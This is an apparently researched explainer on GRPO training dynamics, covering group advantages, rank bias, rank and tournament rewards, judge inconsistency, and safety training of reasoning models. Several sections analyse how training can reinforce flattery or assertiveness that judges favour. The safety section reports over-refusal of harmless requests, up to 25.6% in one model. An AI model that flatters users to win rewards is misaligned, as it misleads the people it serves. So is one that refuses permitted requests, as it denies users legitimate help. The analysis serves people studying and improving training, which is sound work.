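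| Group size | Mixed but missing the rare answer (example) | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Before training, the model solved 10.9% of problems in one attempt and 70.5% within 256. Training with groups of eight therefore made it much more reliable but reduced the total number of problems it could solve. The match between the columns is suggestive but partly reflects the choice of example. For p = 0.1 and τ = 0.004, where the rare answer makes up the same fraction of all correct answers, the peak is at a group size of about 32.

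Plyusov and colleagues' remedy is to multiply every advantage in a group by (1 − share of correct answers)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so that prompts the model nearly always solves have less influence. With groups of eight answers, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, and accuracy on one attempt from 37.3% to 38.6%. The 256-attempt score improved in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods that they tested on mathematics.

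It is less clear that the remedy works by protecting rare answers. Every answer in a group gets the same weight, so the weight cannot favour an unusual solution over a common one. Lowering the learning rate alone achieved most of the gain, raising the 256-attempt score to 69.2%. The remedy also helped in mazes with exactly one correct route, where the model has no alternative solutions to lose. GRPO solved 67% to 77% of these mazes within 256 attempts, depending on group size, and the reweighted version solved 76% to 97%. At least some of the damage must therefore come from training neglecting whole prompts while the model perfects others.

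Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no effect when they varied the group size from 8 to 32 and kept the total number of answers fixed. They measured the average success rate, which can hide a loss of rare solutions.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for that loss directly. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with 32 attempts per theorem. Training raised the chance of success within 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original. They then ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their initial probability and checked which ones training had made more likely. It had usually raised the probability of the most common proofs but almost never that of the rarest, a pattern they call rank bias.

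He, Fried and Welleck attribute rank bias to the optimiser, not to GRPO's objective, which gives equal weight to the same proportional increase in probability for common and rare proofs. A small calculation supports their explanation and shows that larger groups may not remove the bias. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A with probability 0.48 and B with probability 0.02, and 50 wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. Each answer has its own logit.

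The exact gradient of the success rate raises A's logit by 0.24 times the step size and B's by only 0.01 times, because each logit moves in proportion to its answer's probability. Since all the probabilities must sum to one, a small step increases A's probability by 12.7% times the step size and reduces B's by 10.3% times the step size. The rare correct answer becomes less likely while the success rate rises, even with unlimited samples and no group.

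Their main remedy cuts the reward for common correct proofs by up to a quarter, with larger cuts for more common ones, and leaves the reward for wrong proofs at zero. The other takes more gradient steps on each batch. Common proofs soon reach the clipping limit, so the remaining steps work on the rarer ones. Over one pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707 at least once, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the best version, which combined both remedies, 8,065. The new versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong, though the researchers report that the stronger penalty alone was not enough.

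### Habits that every answer shares

Training can miss a behaviour because it is too common. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop flattering its users, but all eight answers to a prompt contain flattery. Even if the judge takes 0.2 off every reward for this, the advantages stay the same because the whole group receives the same deduction.

An idealised update shows what happens when the habit is less than universal. Let training multiply each answer's probability π(y) by 1 + η(r(y) − r̄), where η is a small step size, r(y) is the answer's reward and r̄ is the model's average reward on the prompt. Unlike the logits in the example above, this update raises common and rare answers with the same reward by the same proportion. Let t(y) be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it does not, and let f be the trait's frequency. Adding up the new probabilities of the answers with the trait gives

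change in f = η × (average of t·r − f·r̄) = η × covariance of trait and reward

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals

f(1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If flattering answers earn 0.2 less than plain ones on average, the covariance depends on how common flattery already is.

| Frequency of flattery | Covariance with reward | Groups of eight containing both kinds |
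|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.050 | 99% |
| 90% | −0.018 | 57% |
| 99% | −0.002 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

When 99% of answers flatter, the average push against flattery is a twenty-fifth as strong as when 50% do, even though the judge penalizes flattery just as much. A critic or a fixed baseline would leave this average push the same, because the model produces too few plain answers to learn from. Groups make the correction less steady, because only the 8% of groups that contain a plain answer contribute to it.

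The formula also shows how a trait can spread even when no one rewards it directly. Suppose a checker looks only at the final answer, and flattering answers happen to be correct 60% of the time and plain ones 50%. The covariance between flattery and reward is then positive, so flattery becomes more common.

Training can still change a habit that every answer shares, for several reasons. One is that the answers may differ in degree. If all eight flatter the user and the judge scores the most effusive one highest, training increases the flattery.

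Suppose all eight answers in a group open with the same flattering sentence. Each token of that sentence has the same gradient in every answer, and the eight advantages that multiply it sum to zero, so the direct pushes cancel. The original GRPO, however, divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a group has a correct answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer of 400 tokens with an advantage of −1, each token of their shared opening gets a net weight proportional to 1/100 − 1/400 = +0.0075. Training then reinforces the flattery only because the correct answer was shorter. Dr. GRPO and DAPO don't divide by each answer's own length, so the direct pushes cancel.

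The largest gap is that all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one prompt can change behaviour on another. A model might flatter every user who shows it a poem but only half of those who ask a factual question. If the judge marks flattery down on the factual questions, training reduces it there, and the reduction may well carry over to the poems. If flattery earns more on the factual questions instead, training could also reinforce it on the poems. Such transfer can be strong. In the multiplication experiments by Huang and colleagues, practice on short problems raised the success rate on longer ones that the model had always failed. How far the transfer reaches depends on which prompts the model handles similarly, which can't be determined from the covariance within a prompt.

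A developer who wants to change a habit that appears in every answer therefore needs some answers without it. The model may produce them on related prompts, or when given an instruction or example that leads it to answer differently. A KL penalty makes the change harder if the reference model has the same habit.

### Behaviour the model has already mastered

As models improve, more of the prompts that training passes over are ones they have mastered. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) compared three model sizes early in training. For the smallest model, only 34% of groups mixed correct and wrong answers, and most of the silent groups were all wrong. For the two larger models, 44% and 49% of groups were mixed, and more of the silent groups were all correct. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the share of silent groups rose from 54% early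 in a run on competition mathematics to 62% late in it.

When every answer in a group is correct, the group does not reinforce the correct behaviour, and neither does the true gradient once the success rate reaches 1. If updates from other prompts damage the behaviour, training begins to repair it only when a group contains a failure. The correction is then strong, but at a success rate of 99% only about 8% of groups of eight contain a failure.

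Rules for skipping prompts weaken this repair. GRESO still samples a mastered prompt occasionally, so a failure can eventually show up in the samples. Under Khatri and colleagues' rule, the prompt never returns, so only training on similar prompts can maintain the behaviour.

A KL penalty still acts on groups whose answers all get the same reward, but it protects only behaviour that the reference model already had. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes filtering that removes this protection too, by not applying the KL penalty to the prompts that produce such groups. It reports that training on hard problems was most stable without any KL penalty.

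Evidence on how much mastered behaviour models lose is indirect. Zheng and colleagues report that about 20% of previously silent prompts later became mixed, but this figure includes both all-correct and all-wrong prompts, and becoming mixed is progress for the all-wrong ones.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tracked the all-correct prompts while training models to call software tools (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*). For most of training, such a prompt had more than an 80% chance of being all-correct again on the next pass in single-exchange tasks, and more than 90% in longer conversations. They concluded that a trainer can safely skip these prompts for a while.

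The remaining 10% to 20% may not reflect forgetting. If a model's success rate on a prompt stays at 97%, a group of eight is all-correct only 78% of the time, so a prompt that was all-correct on one pass can easily show a failure on the next without any change in the model. The same chance variation affects Kim and colleagues' figure of 81% for prompts that stayed fully solved from one pass to the next. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to sample mastered prompts many times before and after a period without practice, and none of these studies did so.

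Two broader results suggest that the danger depends on what else the model is learning. After Liu, Qian and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on tool use, its scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning were unchanged or up to 0.7 percentage points higher. Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, Zebra and ARC one after another, for 240 steps each. It tended to forget the earlier tasks while learning the later ones, and the result depended on the order. The best of these runs reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% when the model practised all the tasks together. The model had not necessarily mastered each task before moving on, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fully learned behaviour survives when practice stops.

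## When the least bad answer is rewarded

When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage, because nothing in its group can score lower. But if a judge scores answers on a scale, a failed answer can score above the mean of a poor group, and training then raises its probability.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in a model trained to check solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model reads a problem with one right and one wrong solution and rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Higher ratings mean more confidence that the solution is correct. The reward depends on how far the right solution's rating exceeds the wrong one's.

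| Right solution's rating minus the wrong one's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 |
| −4 or −3 | −2 |

In one example, the model rated the right solution −1 and the wrong one 1, so its answer earned a reward of −1. The mean reward in its group was −1.125, which gave this failed answer an advantage of +0.125. A group of eight has that mean if, for instance, seven answers earn −1 and one earns −2, in which case all eight have failed but seven get a positive advantage. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage.

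### Raising the baseline to a pass mark

CoRPO, short for Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, changes only the baseline:

baseline = the larger of the group mean and a correctness threshold

Here the threshold is 0, which lies between the rewards for success and failure. The failed answer in the example now gets −1 − 0 = −1 instead of +0.125. If the group mean is above 0, it becomes the baseline, and good answers are scored relative to one another as under GRPO. The group mean set the baseline for about 30% of answers early in training and about 80% by the end.

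Garg and colleagues trained separate eight-billion-parameter models on code and on mathematics, then tested each on both subjects.

| Trained on | Tested on | Right at least once in 16 attempts, GRPO | Same, CoRPO | Average accuracy per attempt, GRPO | Same, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Mathematics | 88.8% | 90.1% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Code | Code | 87.8% | 87.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 83.4% | 83.9% | 47.0% | 47.2% |
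| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3% | 88.4% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

CoRPO did better on the subject the model had not trained on and slightly worse on the one it had. On average per attempt, it gained 1.5 points in one transfer test and 0.2 in the other, and it lost about 1.5 on each training subject. This average is probably more informative than whether the model is right at least once in 16 attempts, because the model only has to say which of two solutions is better, and 16 random guesses would almost always include a right answer.

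CoRPO also learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, it solved 75.6% of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO had risen to 80.9% and GRPO had fallen to 81.7%.

### When favouring the less bad answer is correct

A model trained to increase its expected reward has to favour less bad answers over worse ones, although Garg and colleagues regard a positive advantage for a failed answer as an error. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with its own logit. The table shows how a small step along the exact gradient of the expected reward changes them, in units of the step size.

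| Answer | Reward | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | −2 | 0.60 | −0.252 | −0.114 |
| Less bad | −1 | 0.39 | +0.226 | +0.113 |
| Right | +1 | 0.01 | +0.026 | +0.001 |

The less bad answer gains nearly all the probability that the very bad one loses. This calculation uses no groups, so a trainer with a perfect critic would get the same result.

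CoRPO's baseline doesn't prevent it either. In groups of eight, the mean reward on this prompt would almost never exceed 0, so the baseline would stay at 0, and a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The less bad answer gets an advantage of −1 each time it appears. But the very bad answer gets −2 and appears more often, and most of the probability it loses goes to the less bad one. CoRPO therefore guarantees that a failed answer gets a negative advantage, but not that it becomes less likely.

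On average, the threshold does change how much weight different prompts get. On prompts where the group mean is always below the threshold, CoRPO gives the full gradient. On prompts where the mean is always above it, CoRPO gives (G − 1)/G of the gradient, like any mean-centred method. This doubles the relative weight of the hard prompts in groups of two, but raises it by only a seventh in groups of eight. On prompts whose groups fall on both sides of the threshold, the direction of the gradient may change too. The measured differences between CoRPO and GRPO may therefore come more from noise, clipping and the size of individual steps than from a different goal.

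So favouring the less bad answer is a mistake in only two situations. The first is when scores below the threshold are unreliable, so that −1 is no better than −2. Garg and colleagues limit their rule to uncalibrated rewards on tasks where correctness is objective. In their own task, though, the lower grades do seem informative. A model that can only guess which solution is right earns −0.25 on average if it gives moderate ratings and −0.5 if it gives extreme ones, so the difference between −1 and −2 teaches it not to be confidently wrong.

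The climb can also stop before it reaches the threshold. If the less bad answer in the table made up almost all of the model's answers while the right one stayed at 1%, then 92% of groups of eight would contain no right answer and would usually give no training signal. Whether this happens depends on what earns the partial credit. SCOPE-RL's credit for correct sub-answers rewarded steps that a full solution also needs. A program that always prints the same number may also earn partial credit by passing a few tests, but it doesn't bring the model closer to a full solution.

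The threshold is also hard to choose, because developers need one most when the scores are poorly calibrated, and then no particular score clearly marks a correct answer. Garg and colleagues suggest a value near both the passing score for a well-calibrated judge and the model's average reward on problems of medium difficulty.

### Ranks instead of scores

If a judge's scores are unreliable, a developer can ask it to rank answers instead of scoring them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested how unreliable scores can be by having three judge models score travel plans for parties of two to eight people. They made 55 versions of each plan, changing the wording, order or formatting but not the content. For medium- and high-quality plans serving eight people, the variance of the scores between versions was about 2.6 times the variance between repeated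 scorings of the same text.

They also calculated how often such errors mislead GRPO. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from its group's mean, the chance that its advantage has the right sign is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. In groups of eight, the chance is 86% if the two variances are equal and 70% if the errors have four times the variance. As a model improves, its answers become more alike, so the ratio tends to fall.

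Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, replace scores with ranks in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). For tasks that no rule can check, the reward falls in equal steps from 1 for the best answer in the group to 0 for the worst. For tasks with a checker, it is

checker's mark + 0.1 × tanh(last rank / answer's rank − 1)

Tanh turns any positive number into a number between 0 and 1, so the rank can add at most 0.1. That is enough to separate answers with the same mark but not to lift a wrong answer above a right one.

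The ranks come from a model that reads four answers together and puts them in order. The program then re-sorts the whole group, placing correct answers above wrong ones and, among correct answers, shorter ones above much longer ones.

Ranking alone would still penalise a correct answer that came last among eight correct ones. RLRR therefore also limits the advantages, so that a correct answer never gets less than −0.001 and a wrong one never gets more than +0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, training makes the worst answers less likely and barely raises the probability of the best, much as under CoRPO.

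On eight mathematics tests, RLRR with a checker raised average accuracy from GRPO's 53.4% to 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 62.9% to 65.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The gains on two logic tests were larger, from 12.5% to 24.8% and from 54.3% to 64.8%. When Niu and colleagues stopped sorting by correctness, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 47.1% to 45.7%, so the ranking works better when it uses an absolute fact about each answer, in this case whether it is correct.

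They compared ranks and scores more directly on WritingBench, a test of writing in several fields. They trained a small model with each of two existing reward models, first using the scores and then only their order.

| Source of the reward | Scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| First existing reward model | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| Second existing reward model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Their own ranking model | – | 81.33 |

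Converting scores to ranks added 0.8 and 1.6 points. The much larger gain came from the new ranking model, which reads the answers side by side but also learned from different data, so we can't attribute the gain to the comparison alone.

### Tournaments among a model's own answers

Several methods from 2026 rank answers through contests. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026), a judge compares attempts two at a time, judging each pair in both orders. The contest for a group of eight runs as follows.

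1. The model writes one attempt by always choosing the likeliest token, and seven more by sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first, which gives a provisional order.
3. The eight attempts enter a knockout. Strong attempts face weak ones first, so that they don't eliminate each other early.
4. The program ranks the attempts by how far they got and gives them evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0.

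This takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. In a test on travel planning, models trained with the knockout beat fixed reference answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for models trained with every pair.

Evenly spaced rewards give the same advantages in every group. The best of eight answers always gets +1.53 and the worst −1.53, so every group provides a training signal. The best answer gets +1.53 even if all eight are useless.

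In the main comparison on travel planning, Zhang and colleagues report a win rate against the reference answers of 41.8% for *ArenaRL* and 16.4% for GRPO with single scores. But the *ArenaRL* judge read the reasoning and tool use behind each attempt, while the GRPO judge read only the final answer, so the two methods differed in more than ranking. On research tasks, the model trained with *ArenaRL* produced a valid answer 99% of the time and the GRPO model only 17%, so much of the gain on those tasks may come from finishing more often.

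*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the setup constant. It trained a seven-billion-parameter research agent on groups of eight answers and used the same judge model for every method. In the tournament, the judge picks winners from small sets of answers, and the winners earn points and advance. The knockout repeats several times with new draws, and the points are then rescaled so that the highest-scoring answer gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0.

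The best version of the tournament scored 55.09 on a test of research reports. The strongest other method, which scored each part of a rubric separately, reached 50.71, and comparing every pair of answers gave 50.57. However, the ten versions of the tournament ranged from 46.04 to 55.09, and their average of 51.8 was only about one point above the rubric method. Most results come from a single training run, and the same judge model also graded the final reports.

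Training with the contests was also slow. With three repeats, it took 68 hours, compared with about 11 hours for single scores and 89 for comparing every pair. Tournaments had nevertheless become a common point of comparison by October 2026. *MatrixReward* (2026), which proposes another way of scoring open-ended answers, compares its method with both of these and with a third that keeps only the order of the scores.

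### Do judges compare more steadily than they score?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that features that should not matter sway judges more when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. This challenges the argument for ranking, which assumes that judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them. The study recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scoring. The four judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

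Another test used pairs of answers that a program had confirmed followed all the formatting instructions equally well. When scoring the answers separately, the judges gave both the same mark 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judge models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority for that pair. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so this is a hard test. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from judges favouring whichever answer they saw first. A majority of 11 verdicts was enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, but a trainer would then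 need 11 times as many comparisons.

These results are consistent with the gains from ranking. Ranking captures real differences that separate scores miss when they give several answers the same score, but it also creates differences where there are none. It should help most when a group's answers differ in quality by less than the judge's scoring scale can show. If the answers are equally good, separate scores would rightly produce no update, but ranks produce full-sized advantages. As with mistaken scores, these advantages add only noise if the judge picks winners at random, but they teach the model to be assertive if the judge favours assertive answers.

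### Why a win rate cannot record progress

Developers can normally use the average reward to judge whether training is working, but not when the reward is a win rate against the other answers in the group. The win rates in a group always have the same total, so their average is 50% whether the model has improved, stayed the same or got worse. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that their reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, and they judge progress on a separate test.

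Comparing each answer with a fixed opponent would restore an absolute measure, because the reward would again depend only on the prompt and the answer. But this provides a signal only if the model sometimes wins and sometimes loses. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trained research agents, used reports from a stronger model as the opponents. The agent lost nearly every comparison at first, so almost all the rewards were zero and the signal was useless. Scoring the agent's reports separately had failed in the opposite way, with about half the scores close to the maximum.

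Rewarding win rates within a group can also make training cycle between answers. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the model gives these answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against another sample from the same model, C wins 50% of the time and loses 30%, a margin of +0.2. The margin is +0.1 for A and −0.3 for B. Training therefore favours C most, but as C becomes common, B wins more often, and as B becomes common, A does. Gao and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind can produce an update that is not the gradient of any objective. If the judge's preferences follow a consistent order, training does not cycle but moves towards the answer the judge ranks highest.

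### How an answer's effect on the others counts

A win rate is a reward that depends on the rest of the group. For any such reward that treats the other answers alike, the GRPO update multiplies an answer's effect on its groupmates' rewards by Gao and colleagues' weight of −1/(G − 1) instead of +1. The minus sign comes from the baseline, which in its leave-one-out form is the average of the other G − 1 rewards. An answer that raises those rewards raises its own baseline and so lowers its own advantage. Gao and colleagues therefore describe GRPO as a tournament in which each answer gains by beating its groupmates, even if the developer wanted them to work as a team.

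Training on win rates depends on the minus sign. Each extra win for one answer is one fewer for the others, so with a weight of +1 on the others' win rates, the two effects would cancel. With a weight of −1/(G − 1), they add together, and the update favours winners by G/(G − 1) times their own win rate.

The minus sign does harm when rewards are meant to keep answers varied. In Gao and colleagues' survey experiment, the reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. Suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no. In a group of two, the rewards are as follows.

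| Answers | Rewards | Mean-centred advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| No, no | −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Yes, no | 1.2, 0.8 | +0.2, −0.2 |

The penalty for repetition applies only when the two answers match, and then it lowers both rewards equally and cancels out. The model therefore changes only when the answers differ. In that case yes gets the higher reward, so the model ends up always saying yes. This is why the squared error rose to 0.49 under GRPO with two answers.

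Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a model trained with GRPO would end up answering yes 80% of the time with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight and 70% with very large groups, all above the correct 60%. In the experiment, GRPO's error was about 0.18 with both groups of four and groups of eight.

The corrected estimator that lowered the error to 0.08, Team-GRPO, gives each answer an advantage equal to G times the change it makes in the group's average reward:

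advantage = G × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without this answer)

When rewards are based on comparing pairs of answers, the program can compute the second average from comparisons it has already made. A group of two needs a different baseline because the one remaining answer has no other answer to be compared with.

Team-GRPO also helped with open-ended prompts, where the reward was quality multiplied by variety. Training again used groups of two. Out of ten samples, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers on average, the GRPO model 2.65 and the Team-GRPO model 4.56. The GRPO model's first sample was better, scoring 9.04 for quality against 8.51 for Team-GRPO, so a developer who needs only one good answer may prefer GRPO.

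### Where the comparison and the KL penalty balance

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, ask which answers a model gives once training has settled. They treat the result as a way of combining two sets of preferences, those expressed by the rewards and those of the reference model, which the KL penalty protects. Usual training on human feedback multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. GRPO combines the two differently:

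π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (a(y) − ā)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the reference probability, a(y) is the average advantage of answer y against groups drawn from the trained model, and ā is the average of a(y) over the model's answers. The formula leaves out clipping. In groups of two, the standardised advantage keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so a(y) is the chance that y wins minus the chance that it loses. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this reward term matches the one in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that learns from pairwise preferences without assigning scores.

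Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the reference model gives the better one 10% of the time. With β = 0.04, cited as the default in a common training library, the formulas give these final probabilities for the better answer.

| Difference in reward | Usual training on human feedback | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 58% | 96% | 99.9% |
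| 0.80 | over 99.9% | 96% | 99.9% |

When two answers differ in reward by only 0.01, the usual training on human feedback barely moves the model from its reference, but GRPO trains it to give the better answer almost every time, even if both are bad.

An inconsistent judge weakens this effect but does not remove it. If the judge prefers one answer in 60% of comparisons, a model trained in groups of two ends up giving that answer 82% of the time. A judge's slight preference for assertive wording can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

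Dropping the division by the standard deviation makes the size of the reward difference matter again. In groups of two, a difference of 0.01 then raises the better answer's probability only from 10% to 11%, while a difference of 0.80 raises it to 91%. The result is still the same whether the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or −1.1 and −1.9.

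## Safety training when every answer is unsafe, or every answer is safe

If a model refuses a dangerous request all eight times, its group gives no learning signal. The same is true if it complies all eight times, even though it then badly needs correcting. Both cases are common in safety training because models tend to treat a given request the same way every time.

### When no sampled answer is safe

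Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, applied plain GRPO to reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They used harmful prompts and a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Half the groups of eight answers contained no safe answer. On the hardest prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high throughout training while those answers became more varied. They measured variety by semantic entropy, which rises as answers spread over more meanings.

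The silent groups follow from the formula for identical scores. To explain the growing variety, Chen and colleagues ask what still acts on the model when the reward is silent. In their setup two terms remain. One is the KL penalty, with strength λ_KL. The other is an entropy bonus, with strength λ_H, which pays the model for spreading its probability over more answers so that it keeps exploring. Suppose that every answer within the model's reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. The two terms then add up to

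λ_KL × (average of log π_ref) − (λ_KL + λ_H) × (average of log π)

where both averages are over the model's own answers. Maximising this, with the probabilities summing to one, gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

With no entropy bonus, α is 1 and the model returns to the reference model. With a bonus, α is below 1, and raising the reference model's probabilities to the power α brings them closer together. Both strengths were 1.0 in these experiments, so α was one half. If the reference model gives three unsafe answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the trained model gives them about 70%, 22% and 7% of the time, so its unsafe answers become more varied.

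The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that no safe answer is within reach. Suppose instead that the reference model refuses 0.1% of the time and gives the three unsafe answers 90%, 9% and 0.9% of the time. The same flattening raises the refusal rate to 2.3%, and the share of groups of eight that contain a refusal rises from 0.8% to 17%. So the entropy bonus can also help a model sample a safe answer. How much probability it moves to safe answers depends on how many of the unlikely answers are safe and how many are unsafe.

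If every reachable answer earns the same reward, changing the policy does not change the expected reward. Even a trainer with a perfect critic would be left with the same two terms, so the theorem does not describe a fault of group comparison.

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained four models for 4,500 steps, using nine prompts per step and eight answers to each prompt. They then had a classifier judge one answer to each prompt in three tests of harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak). A fourth test, XSTest, measures how often the models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The safety error is the average of the four rates. The table shows the results for plain GRPO, with the rate of harmful answers averaged over the first three tests.

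| Model | Safety error, before and after | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% → 24.94% | 29.8% → 33.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% → 15.52% | 26.0% → 20.0% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% → 24.69% | 57.9% → 30.8% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% → 16.12% | 52.0% → 13.0% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

GRPO can make a model safer, since it cut the last model's harmful answers by three quarters. On Qwen3-4B, harmful answers fell on two of the three tests, and the overall rise comes from StrongREJECT, where they went from 8% to 32%. That increase is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the test answers, but there was only one training run, and a second might not repeat it.

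The strong KL penalty is probably also part of the reason unsafe answers persisted under plain GRPO. Its strength of 1.0 is 25 times the 0.04 that Vojnovic and Yun cite as a common default, and it pulls the model towards a reference model that is itself unsafe.

### Showing the model a safe answer

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Beacon, which adds four parts to GRPO. A filter drops the two answers with the middle advantages from each group of eight. The model also learns to imitate prepared answers to the harmful prompts, called safe references, including their reasoning. Separate rewards score answers to harmful prompts on safety alone, and answers to harmless prompts on safety, usefulness and honesty. Finally, an extra KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

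Beacon had the lowest safety error on all four models, between 1.69% and 16.26%. The ranking held on Qwen3-8B when GPT-6 or human annotators were the judges. Four kinds of automated attack succeeded against Beacon 1.3% of the time on average, compared with about 12% for plain GRPO.

The parts of Beacon matter more for the question of silence than the total does. These are results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Safety error | Harmless requests refused | Safe answers sampled for harmful prompts |
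|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.52% | 2.0% | – |
| With the filter | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.34% |
| With the filter and safe references | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.74% |
| With the filter, separate rewards and anchor | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.38% |
| All four parts | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.64% |

Adding safe references to the filter roughly doubled the share of safe answers, from 24.34% to 49.74%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the references make up for the missing signal. But the version with separate rewards and the anchor reached 50.38% without references. The references lowered the safety error by 2.8 points in both comparisons, so they seem to help, but the doubling is weak evidence that they do so by making up for the missing signal.

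The largest gain in the table comes from adding the filter to plain GRPO. The filter keeps the answers with the strongest contrast, so it can't help with silent groups, which have none. If the settings were otherwise the same, most of Beacon's gain therefore came from making better use of mixed groups, not from getting a training signal out of silent ones.

Some rows in the error column may count only harmful answers. The third row's 2.36% cannot be the usual average of four tests, because a refusal rate of 14.4% on one of them would alone add 3.6 points to the average. The difference in error between plain GRPO and the filter is large either way.

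Giving an advantage to groups with little or no training signal did not by itself help. Chen and colleagues tried three existing methods that do this (NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO), and their safety error rates were 16.1% to 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO's 15.5%. This fits the average score of a failed answer, which implies that when a model hardly ever refuses, pushing it away from one way of complying mostly moves it towards others.

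Beacon's safe references came from *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which does not use reinforcement learning. Its method is based on the guess that a model that complies with a harmful request can often still recognise the harm.

1. The program puts an instruction in front of each harmful prompt, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The model answers with this instruction in view, reasoning first. It answers harmless prompts without it.
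3. A safety classifier discards the unsafe answers.
4. The model learns to imitate the remaining answers, now without the instruction.

The first step can give the trainer safe answers that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. A model that refuses a request once in a thousand attempts may refuse it most of the time when told to.

| Model | Plain GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
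| Qwen3-4B | 24.94% | 5.05% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.52% | 4.50% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 24.69% | 29.46% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 16.12% | 19.09% | 6.27% |

ThinkSafe did far better than GRPO on the Qwen3 models and somewhat worse on the DeepSeek models. On the last model, GRPO's lower average also counts its refusals of 25.6% of harmless requests, so it gave even fewer harmful answers than the average suggests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkSafe can only bring out knowledge the model already has, which may be why it works unevenly.

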